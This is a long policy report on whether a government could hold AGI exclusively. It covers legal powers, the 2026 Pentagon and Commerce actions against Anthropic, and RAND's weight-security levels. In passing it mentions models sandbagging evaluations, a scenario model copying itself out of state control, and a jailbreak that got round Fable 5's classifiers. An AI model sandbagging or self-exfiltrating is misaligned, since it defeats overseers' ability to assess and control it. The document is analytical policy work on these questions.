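# Could a Government Keep AGI Under Tight Control? The Containment Scenario and the Dispute over a Clean Threshold

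## What the scenario assumes and what it would take

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that would match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. Several companies intend to build it. Some forecasts and policy proposals describe a controlled-AI scenario, in which a government, usually that of the United States or China, takes charge of such a system and decides who may use, study or copy it. Whether a state could do this depends on law, computer security, the speed of rival projects, how valuable the system is while access to it is restricted, and whether officials would recognize an AGI if they had one.

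### Terms

People disagree about what counts as AGI. The earliest definition in METR's *AGI*, a short survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, comes from a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. That definition already included military use, covering systems usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels in 2023, from "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person at non-physical tasks) to "Superhuman" (better than every skilled person), and put systems such as ChatGPT on the lowest. Others define AGI by its economic results, either $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10 per cent. METR's own working definition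 is a system that can do "the vast majority" of non-physical work as well as an expert, including difficult projects that take months.

The choice of threshold determines when a government that plans to act on AGI's arrival would do so. If it used DeepMind's lowest level of AGI, it would have acted in 2023. If it waited for 10 per cent growth, it would act after the technology had spread through the economy, when there would be little left to contain.

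Except for the financial ones, these definitions depend on how many kinds of task a system can do. A narrow system, such as a chess program, does one kind, while a general system can do many, like a chatbot that drafts a contract and then fixes a computer program. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability in nearly every cognitive field.

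A government would physically hold a file and a great many chips. The file contains the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Compute is the computation used to train or run it, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, notes that training takes tens of thousands of chips, and that the developer can then run copies in parallel, equivalent to hundreds of thousands of automated workers. A thief with the weights but only a few chips would therefore have the model but could not run it at that scale.

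### Degrees of control

Writers who disagree about "government control of AI" often mean different amounts of control. The lightest form is informal oversight. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of five fictional scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes officials joining company boards while the National Security Agency vets AI staff. The companies cooperate because they prefer partnership to regulation. The government learns what the companies have but gains little else.

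Under restricted access, the state decides what may be released. In another of the five futures, the United States and China both forbid their companies to release more capable models but do not restrict internal development.

Soft nationalisation means the state steers the companies through contracts, orders, stakes and oversight without owning them outright. Bengio describes one version, a public-private partnership that does most frontier work under a secured government umbrella and lets safe commercial products spin off. Another instrument is the golden share, which gives a government a veto when public safety is at stake. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim lists it among the ideas being discussed, alongside a larger public role in computing and electricity along the lines of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American public power agency.

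In the most extreme version, a single state project controls the weights, the chips and the staff. Bengio, writing in 2024, thought outright nationalisation unlikely under the conditions of the time. By 2026, people were debating it openly. Ackerman (2026) demands it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer opposes it in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describing such calls as something every major technological revolution brings.

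Only the state project, and perhaps a strong form of soft nationalisation, would give a government what the controlled-AI scenario requires. A state that only supervises a company does not decide who may copy the weights on that company's servers.

### The scenario in the planning literature

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, works through the far end of the scale for the United States. She takes no position on whether centralisation is likely or wise; if it is plausible, she argues, somebody should plan for it. Her premises are that AGI could arrive this decade, that it could threaten national and global security, and that private companies are building it with very little oversight. She adds two reasons why Washington might step in. RAND researchers found that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined state without government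 help, and a congressional commission on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024. (Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast a government project in the same year.)

Hastings-Woodhouse says there are four priorities for such a project but describes only three: keep assessing how hard it is to align the system (make it behave as intended), keep the option of giving up the race if the evidence turns bad, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse then lists seven safety features.

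The first four concern the inside of the project. Technical teams report to the leadership at fixed intervals, whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a capability on a predefined list. For emergencies, she would adapt CRITIC, a government channel for urgent intelligence that in its first year cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Under the pause protocols, any member of the technical staff can immediately pause a training run, but a longer pause needs more senior approval. Before each new stage, the team must present a safety case, a structured argument based on evidence that it is safe to continue. A civilian board of technical experts, with binding powers from Congress, votes on the safety case. Auditors check that people follow the rules, and a separate team works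 only on estimating the risk.

The other three are a geopolitics division, a verification project and a plan for automated research. The geopolitics division tracks rivals and prepares for crises such as a Chinese AGI or the theft of the weights. It stays separate from the builders so that nobody exaggerates a rival's progress to justify haste. The verification project develops ways to check compliance with a future treaty. The plan for automated research limits how much AI systems may speed up the work, because a thirtyfold speed-up could require thirty times the hours of human review.

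Most of these measures take effect only once the government has the project, after somebody has recognised the moment and won the legal argument. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends investing heavily in security against theft and planning for crisis diplomacy in case it fails, since nobody can recall stolen weights. She also concedes that developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can make convincing safety cases for them, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. Pausing would conflict with what she thinks is the likely motive for founding the project, which is to reach AGI before an adversary.

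Özcan and colleagues put central state control into two of their five futures. In "Arms Race", the US President moves the three leading companies into government-owned data centres cut off from outside networks, and only about 200 people know. China finds out quickly but waits until the American models have improved. In 2027 it steals the weights of several of them with an insider's help, and by June it has caught up. It later falls behind again because it lacks infrastructure and practical know-how. "Diplomacy" has two endings. In the darker one, "Unstable Pause", a company may run research agents for twelve months on government-approved projects inside classified Energy Department clusters, and Beijing follows within days. In "Take-off", both governments find state-run projects cumbersome and instead give their favoured companies subsidies, chips and classified data. The team chose the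 five stories for variety and did not rank them by likelihood, so the two-in-five share does not measure how probable central control is. The two stories do show step by step how such control might work, and neither leaves one government as the sole holder of the technology.

Security officials have also considered the scenario. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and Canada's Privy Council Office held in Ottawa in March 2025, with about 30 participants from government, research and industry. It combines five speeds of progress, two states of controllability and three patterns of competition (many leading actors, two, or one) into 30 possible scenarios and develops a handful of them. In one version of "Hypercompetition", governments hold the system, because the United States and China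 have each merged their companies into a national programme that the executive runs through the military. In "Hyperpower", a single actor, which may be a government, has the only controllable superintelligence.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota skip the AGI stage. They expect it to be short and unstable, because whoever has one human-level system can immediately run many copies at higher speed. If they are right, a government that waits for AGI before acting has very little time, and they recommend bringing AI companies under democratic state control before those companies reach superintelligence. The single holder need not be a state. According to Antena 3's *Sam Altman avertizează asupra unui scenariu „îngrozitor” în cursa AI*, a Romanian news report, OpenAI's chief executive described three outcomes to his staff in October 2026, none of them a national project: a global authority over the industry,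 one shared global laboratory, or what he called the terrible outcome, a single company strong enough to eliminate its competitors.

### Two things it is not

The controlled-AI scenario differs from a ban on building AGI because it requires somebody to have the system. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called in November 2026 for Congress to "ban artificial superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, not for a government laboratory to build it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has also proposed a ban rather than a state project. Cass-Beggs and da Mota make the same distinction, treating a coordinated global ban, which they think would be hard to maintain, as a variant of their pre-AGI scenario. Bans and state projects both need a threshold that officials can recognise and some knowledge of where the chips are.

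The word "control" causes the other confusion, because it also names the engineering problem of making a model do what its operators want. Who holds a model is a separate question from whether it obeys, so a government could have sole possession of a model that does not follow its instructions. The two problems overlap when a model copies itself to somebody else's servers, which ends the state's exclusive hold just as theft by a spy would. Özcan and colleagues include such an escape in "Diplomacy". Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider reliable human control of a superintelligence highly unrealistic on short timelines, and assume it in some scenarios only to see what would follow. The same assumption is useful here, because a government with a perfectly obedient model could still lose it to a thief or be overtaken by a rival.

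### Five conditions

For the scenario to hold, a government has to manage five things:

1. Recognise the system in time, while few people have it.
2. Take control of it, with legal powers that reach the company, its staff and its chips.
3. Prevent theft and copying. This covers the weights and the methods behind them, and also distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of the first.
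4. Stay ahead of rivals who are building their own.
5. Get enough value from a system it does not release to justify the cost and resist the pressure to sell.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota list factors that would reduce the number of leading actors: nationalisation or forced mergers, strong cybersecurity, closed access to the best models, limits on chips and other inputs, sabotage of competitors, and a sudden jump by whoever first automates AI research. These fall under conditions two to four. The list doesn't cover recognition or value, which are easy to take for granted.

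The state needs all five conditions to hold, so containment can fail if just one of them does. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has an 80 per cent chance of holding. If they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. They are not independent, so the chance could be anywhere from zero, if no two ever failed together, to 80 per cent, if they always held or failed together.

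Some of the links between the conditions help the government. Early recognition leaves more time to secure the weights, and secure weights lengthen the lead. But other links work against it. In "Arms Race", the American project alarms Beijing, which responds with a crash programme and a burglary. In "Unstable Pause", the ban on release keeps outside researchers away from the models they are trying to make safe. Isolation from outside networks protects the weights but makes the system less useful. A government that does very well on the third condition may do worse on the fifth as a result.

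Control can also be partial or temporary. A state might hold the best model while nearly everyone has last year's, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume in all their scenarios that systems below the frontier are widely available. A state might also guard one set of weights for a decade but lose exclusive control of the capability within a year because someone else worked out how to build an equivalent model. Capability containment, which means keeping the ability from spreading, is much harder than guarding the weights. Any claim that a government could keep AGI under tight control therefore needs to specify what the government would control and for how long.

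### What a clean threshold would be

To recognise an AGI in time, a government needs a trigger, an observation or measurement on which it will act. The easiest trigger would be a clean threshold, which has three properties. It is sharp, so few systems fall in a grey zone around it. Observers can tell at the time that a system has reached it. It is also consequential, meaning that much more is possible just beyond it than just before it.

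A nuclear explosion passes all three, and a network of more than 330 stations monitors for one. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but in a data centre they would find no physical trace that distinguishes a permitted AI computation from a forbidden one.

Each candidate for an AGI threshold seems to fail at least one test. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, until it was revoked in January 2025. That threshold is sharp, and a company can count its own FLOP, but nothing in particular happens to a model when it crosses it. Profits of $100 billion are easy to verify but would probably come after the developer had sold the system widely. METR's working definition is certainly consequential, but "the vast majority" of non-physical work sets no exact cutoff.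 Even a sharp change could escape notice if a model deliberately underperformed in evaluations, a behaviour that researchers call sandbagging.

A government can still pick a line by convention, as Biden did. But if officials pick it too early, they have to persuade courts and companies to accept the seizure of a system that looks much like last year's product. If they pick it too late, the weights, the methods and the people may already have spread. Hastings-Woodhouse combines three reporting triggers and sets them well below the level that would force a pause, which is sensible if no single signal is enough. The companies' own practice shows how much judgement goes into such lines. By her account, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. The computer scientists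 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that AI has a clean threshold. If they are right, a government would have to justify its timing before it could secure the system.

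## How a government could take control

### The forecast of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast is the best-known account of how the United States might take over and run AGI development. He expected spending, compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow about a hundredfold, with a further gain from "unhobbling", his word for removing the practical handicaps that stop a model from using what it knows. He thought this would be enough to produce an AGI that could do every cognitive job at great scale and speed. Such a system would be essential to military competition with China, so officials would eventually guard the methods behind it as closely as the blueprints of the B-21 bomber. Sometime between late 2026 and 2028, a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site while the country built a trillion-dollar cluster of chips in record time. Aschenbrenner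 called this "The Project". He suggested that the government could get much the same result without owning it outright, through a joint venture held together by defence contracts.

One reply is that his premises are right but don't imply a government project. Electricity also spread fast, and every tank and missile depends on it, yet no government moved its electrical engineers into a secret laboratory like Los Alamos, where the first atomic bombs were designed. Steel, explosives, computing and the internet have similar histories. A state normally controls the last few steps in making a weapon and buys the rest from private industry, often as one customer among many. Someone with plenty of electricity and jet engines still cannot build a stealth bomber without the blueprints and the right engineers. Nuclear weapons are the exception because governments directly oversee so much of their supply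 chain.

On this view, a lot depends on how much work it takes to adapt an AI model for military use. Aschenbrenner's own evidence suggests it takes a lot. GPT-4 by itself solved about 2 per cent of the real programming problems in a test called SWE-bench, but 14 to 23 per cent with Devin, a program that gave it tools and a way to work in steps, which engineers call scaffolding. An army could buy the model on the open market, add its own scaffolding and classified data, and keep only those additions secret.

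The weak point in the reply is that scaffolding is easy to build. A few engineers at a start-up can make a decent version in months, whereas the clusters Aschenbrenner had in mind would cost a hundred billion dollars or more. A state that wants to deny AGI to a rival has to guard the step that the rival can't easily repeat, and private companies carry out that step. So the reply explains how an army could keep its own AI applications secret, which is a smaller aim than keeping the general capability from China.

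The models of 2026 provided evidence for both sides. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, describes its Claude Mythos 5 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. This makes it much closer to a finished weapon than GPT-4 was. But Anthropic also put a version of the model with stronger safeguards on general sale, as a company would with an ordinary industrial product.

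A government might be able to take control without a project or a formal order. Officials could visit each leading laboratory, explain that nothing is official yet, and ask to be kept informed. Both sides would know that existing law on military technology allows much more coercive measures. The companies would probably cooperate, and the state could increase its control as the evidence for AGI accumulated. This informal route needs no vote in Congress. It also partly avoids the recognition problem, because officials can start years before anyone agrees on what counts as AGI and never have to specify when it arrived.

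The precedents are mixed. The US government dramatically slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and moderately slowed that of missile technology, but it failed to contain cryptography, which people can copy as a file, just like a model's weights. Informal pressure also works best inside a country's own borders. The first demonstration frightening enough to make a government act might come when the methods, and enough chips to use them, are already widespread. In that case, the government would take over a lead of perhaps a year.

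### What the law can compel

Unless Congress passed a law for AGI, as it did for atomic energy in 1946, a president who wanted more than cooperation would have to use narrower powers from statutes written for other purposes. He probably could not simply seize a company. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over the steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. The Constitution also requires the government to pay compensation for property it takes.

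The Defense Production Act of 1950 reaches furthest into a company's operations. The president can use it to make a firm accept government contracts and fill them ahead of other orders, and to allocate scarce materials, which today might include chips. The Act also lets the president demand information from an industry, a power President Biden relied on for his 2023 reporting rule. It does not transfer ownership and is poorly suited to banning a product from sale, although an order claiming all of a company's computing capacity would come close to a ban. It is unclear whether officials could use the Act to make a developer retrain a model to remove built-in limits, because a priority order normally covers something the firm already supplies.

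A government can take an equity stake in a company if it has the company's consent or some other leverage. In August 2025 the US government took about a tenth of the chip maker Intel, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised. Earlier that year it received a golden share in US Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the firm. A minority stake gives officials some influence and a share of the profits, while a golden share lets them block specific decisions, which could in principle include the release of a model. Neither puts the model's weights on a government server. Kim lists a golden share in the AI developers only as one of the ideas under discussion.

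### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Procurement law lets the state refuse to buy a product and forbid its suppliers to use it in government work. The Pentagon used that power against Anthropic in 2026. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the company held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. It refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" without those restrictions, and Anthropic said no. On 27 February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove the company from the federal supply chain.

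Hegseth formally found on 3 March that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

The two courts reached different results because they applied different statutes. Section 3252 of the military code defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 27 August a federal district court in northern California held that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith is not an adversary, and set aside the designation made under that section. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the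 federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that Anthropic manipulates Claude in this sense when it trains the model to decline certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as finding that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges added that they had "no quarrel" with the California decision. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

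So the exclusion from defence work stood after September, though the ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government. The appeals court's reasoning could apply to every developer, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. Under this reading, the Pentagon may treat such refusals as a supply chain risk if it fears they will stop the model from doing authorised work. That gives officials some influence over how models are trained, but only at developers unwilling to lose defence contracts. In this case the Pentagon ended up with less access to frontier AI than it had in January.

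### Export controls and the deemed-export rule

Export law comes closest to an off switch. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require a licence before a company sends controlled goods, software or technology abroad. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts as an export, unless that person is a permanent resident. For example, releasing it to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco counts as an export to Canada.

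The bureau can also impose a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation, by sending a single company a confidential "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

How far this reaches into AI depends on what the government wants to control. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considers the weights the best fit because they are the actual technology. But customers who use Claude never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would mainly affect the company's own foreign staff. A model's outputs might count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary for building cyberattack tools. Access to the running model is the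 hardest to fit, because regulators have not traditionally treated foreign use of American online software as an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring such remote access under the law.

Even on the broadest reading, an export order can only prohibit actions, so Commerce cannot use one to make a company hand over its weights or work for the government. Commerce also cannot use one to keep a model from American citizens.

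### The June order, day by day

On 2 June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary process for the US government to review frontier models before release. Shortly afterwards, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), Anthropic gave officials a preview of its next model and worked with them to reduce the risks. Anthropic also reports that it, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards.

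On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block requests that appear to ask for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

Between 9 and 12 June, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, later said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

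At 5:21 on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

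On 16 June, Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter. In it, he cited a provision for interim controls on emerging technology and a rule on military-intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. He did not mention cybersecurity. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds his use of the military-intelligence rule odd, because the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

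**23 June.** A legal technology company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government, arguing that using a model through the internet is not an export.

On 26 June, Lutnick eased the order for Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), allowed "certain trusted partners" on an attached list to use the model, as well as foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The list covered major American firms and government agencies.

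**30 June.** Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. Fable 5 came back the next day.

The two sides never agreed on how serious the flaw was. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak a narrow technique that turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported running the same tasks on other models. It said several could find the same vulnerabilities, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in the results, but its tests are specific enough for others to repeat, and the government had offered no comparable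 technical account when it issued the order. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites a third possible explanation, a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to the model. It finds that curious, since the government would plausibly have told Anthropic, which did not mention it.

The legal basis was no clearer. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could answer that access allows distillation, but by the same reasoning, access shouldn't count as a release just because someone could laboriously extract the technology. The withdrawal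 came a week after the lawsuit, so the government got its 18 days without first having to defend that theory before a judge.

### The price of the order and the terms of the settlement

Anthropic's customers lost the model immediately and without warning. The company said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. The order also shut out some of the researchers who might have fixed the flaw. Rozenshtein thinks a lasting rule like this would make it very difficult for American developers to keep the foreign talent they depend on.

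Tight control may also send foreign buyers elsewhere, an effect that is less visible. William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, describes the problem in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the Washington think tank CSIS. If the government controls too little, adversaries get the technology, but if it controls too much, American firms lose the revenue that pays for their next products, and customers turn to foreign alternatives, which then improve. He lists night-vision equipment, commercial satellites, high-performance computers, encryption and semiconductors as cases where this has happened before. Reinsch still considers uncontrolled access to AI dangerous, and he does not believe that technical fixes last. He concludes that no option is clearly better, and that innovating faster than a competitor has always worked better than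 trying to slow it down. Eighteen days were probably too short to drive many customers to a rival for good, but a controlled AGI would stay off the market for years, so his argument applies to it with much more force.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, lists three promises Anthropic made in return for the withdrawal: to look for security problems and deal with them unprompted, to help write standards for later models, and to tell officials about malicious activity. Anthropic's own list also promises designated agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. The company will assign technical staff to work beside government testers and set aside a significant amount of compute for government research. It also trained a new classifier that blocks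 the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests.

This is a mild form of soft nationalisation. Ownership did not change, and Anthropic presents the commitments as an extension of nearly two years of joint testing. But the company made them while its main product was under an order that the government could lift or keep. The commitments will last longer than the order did, and they give officials early knowledge of what the next model can do, which the order could not.

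### How far the June precedent stretches

A cabinet secretary stopped public access to Fable 5, one of the most capable models in the world, within hours by sending a letter, and the company obeyed although it disagreed. He needed neither a vote in Congress nor a court order. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. If officials had been convinced that Fable 5 was an AGI, the same letter would have taken it off the market just as fast.

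But officials did not think that, and the order came three days after the release. The government had already seen the model and allowed its release, but changed its mind because an outside company reported that the model could help with cyberattacks. Nobody had to decide how general the model was. A specific hazard is a more workable trigger than AGI because testers can show an official a jailbreak in an afternoon. It is also much narrower. A model that was excellent at research and engineering but had no embarrassing security flaw might not have prompted the order.

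The shutdown was also partly accidental. The order legally covered only foreigners, but Americans lost the model too because Anthropic could not tell them from foreign users. A company that verifies nationality could comply with the next order and keep selling at home. The order also worked only because the model ran on the company's servers. Lutnick could not have recalled an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. As Reddie puts it, export controls regulate things, but in this case access to a capability crossed the border.

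Anthropic kept the weights throughout the 18 days. The government decided who could use Fable 5, which is one part of the controlled-AI scenario, but it could not run the model independently and got no use out of it while it was off. If Anthropic's tests are right, the government also did not contain the capability in question, because anyone could get the same help from a model that was still on sale.

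### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The government's next steps were softer. On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as designed, and to try to prevent their AI tools from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that the accord seems to have no legal force, and that Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI even though some industry leaders have asked for it.

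On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" in documents other than statutes (STL.News, *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy*, 2026). This creates a problem for anyone who wants the government to act when superintelligence arrives, because official documents will already use the term for existing AI.

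Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its three vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and its members include Vice President Vance and Hegseth, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force has 120 days, until early 2027, to report on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models, and the harm that too much regulation might do. Under its charter, it will reportedly consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a requirement would help with recognition, since in June the government learned of the jailbreak only because Amazon chose to report it.

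For now the Force has no powers of its own over the companies. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the Force will recommend how the government could respond better "under existing authorities". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress. The accord, the renaming order and the charter add no formal powers beyond those Lutnick and Hegseth had already used.

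Late 2026 is early in Aschenbrenner's window, so events have not refuted him. He was right that AI would become a matter for the national security state. The country's intelligence chief now coordinates AI policy, and the Pentagon and the Commerce Department have both used national security law against a leading developer. But he expected the state and the laboratories to join forces, and the two strongest interventions of 2026 pushed them apart. One removed a frontier model from the Pentagon's systems, and the other took a model away from its users. The companies kept their researchers and their weights, and the public plans of autumn 2026 included neither a secure site nor a merged team. The informal route describes the year better. Officials tested models early, asked for changes, and resorted to a formal order when a company refused.

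### The case against government control

Thierer, who thinks every technological revolution brings calls for government control, would consider even this much a mistake. *The Fable Fiasco*, published by his institute, R Street, is similarly sceptical of the June order. It argues that export controls work only where goods pass through physical chokepoints, because inspectors track them by serial number and check where they end up, and that software has nothing equivalent. It also notes that the executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing, and that ten days later the government was in effect demanding a licence.

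The enforcement argument is too broad. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, those servers are a chokepoint, and the June order took effect there within hours. The argument is much stronger for weights that have already spread. The historical argument is hard to weigh. Past alarms about new technologies show only that people often overreact, and the same record includes nuclear weapons, which governments took over and few people would now hand back to private firms.

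The stronger part of the case is about arbitrary power, and the events of 2026 support it. The government acted against a single company that it was already fighting in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that developers and their customers worried about how readily the government would intervene. A state that held an AGI would have far more power to favour and punish, and fewer outsiders could check its reasons.

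Anthropic instead concluded from its own treatment that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a fair, transparent process based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have this power days before the letter arrived, along with protection against political favouritism. Thierer's side objects that a licensing statute would make the government's hold on the industry permanent. But the government intervened in June without such a statute. Just Security says Commerce may have to send more one-off, private orders unless officials are willing to consider broader safety rules for AI.

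## Keeping the system from being stolen or copied

A government that won the legal argument over an AGI would possess a file that other states badly want, and a state project would have to guard that file against theft from the first day. The Commerce Department did not have this problem in June 2026 because Fable 5's weights stayed on Anthropic's servers.

### Why a model is harder to guard than a bomb

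The owner of a stolen bomb will notice that it is missing, but the owner of a model may not notice that someone has copied its weights, because the original file stays in place. According to RAND (2024), the study of weight security that most later work builds on, GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less for about every 750 words. A thief skips the data collection, training and research, and needs only the chips to run the model and a description of its architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal.

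A model is harder to lock away than a bomb, which a government can leave in a bunker for years. Computers have to read the model's weights every time it answers a question, and staff need some form of access to train, test and speed it up. RAND lists 38 ways to get at the weights, including stolen passwords, bribery, tampered equipment, electromagnetic emissions and armed break-ins, and attackers have used the vast majority of them. One tool, a $180 USB cable, gives its owner full remote control of a computer. The defender has to cover every route, because a strong defence against hackers won't stop a bribed engineer. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly.

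The size of the weights file helps the defender. If the weights took up two terabytes and the only line out of the building carried one megabit per second, sending them out would take about 185 days, yet the same line could carry thousands of words of answers every second. Some of RAND's experts thought such bandwidth limits were incredibly useful, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

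The limits do not protect the methods behind the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up study for RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a valuable technique. Much of the underlying science is already published. Someone who learns the methods can also build the next model, while stealing the weights provides only one finished model.

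### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Ordinary commercial security products, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, reviews by outsiders |
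| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits on output built into the hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states give top priority | Complete isolation from outside networks, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

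Most valuable secrets never attract the attacker in the last row, but a rival state would probably make stealing an American AGI a top priority. A government that wanted sole possession would therefore need SL5. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could achieve SL5 yet and that a developer would probably need help from the national security agencies to do so.

The levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the highest ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top state operation. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most.

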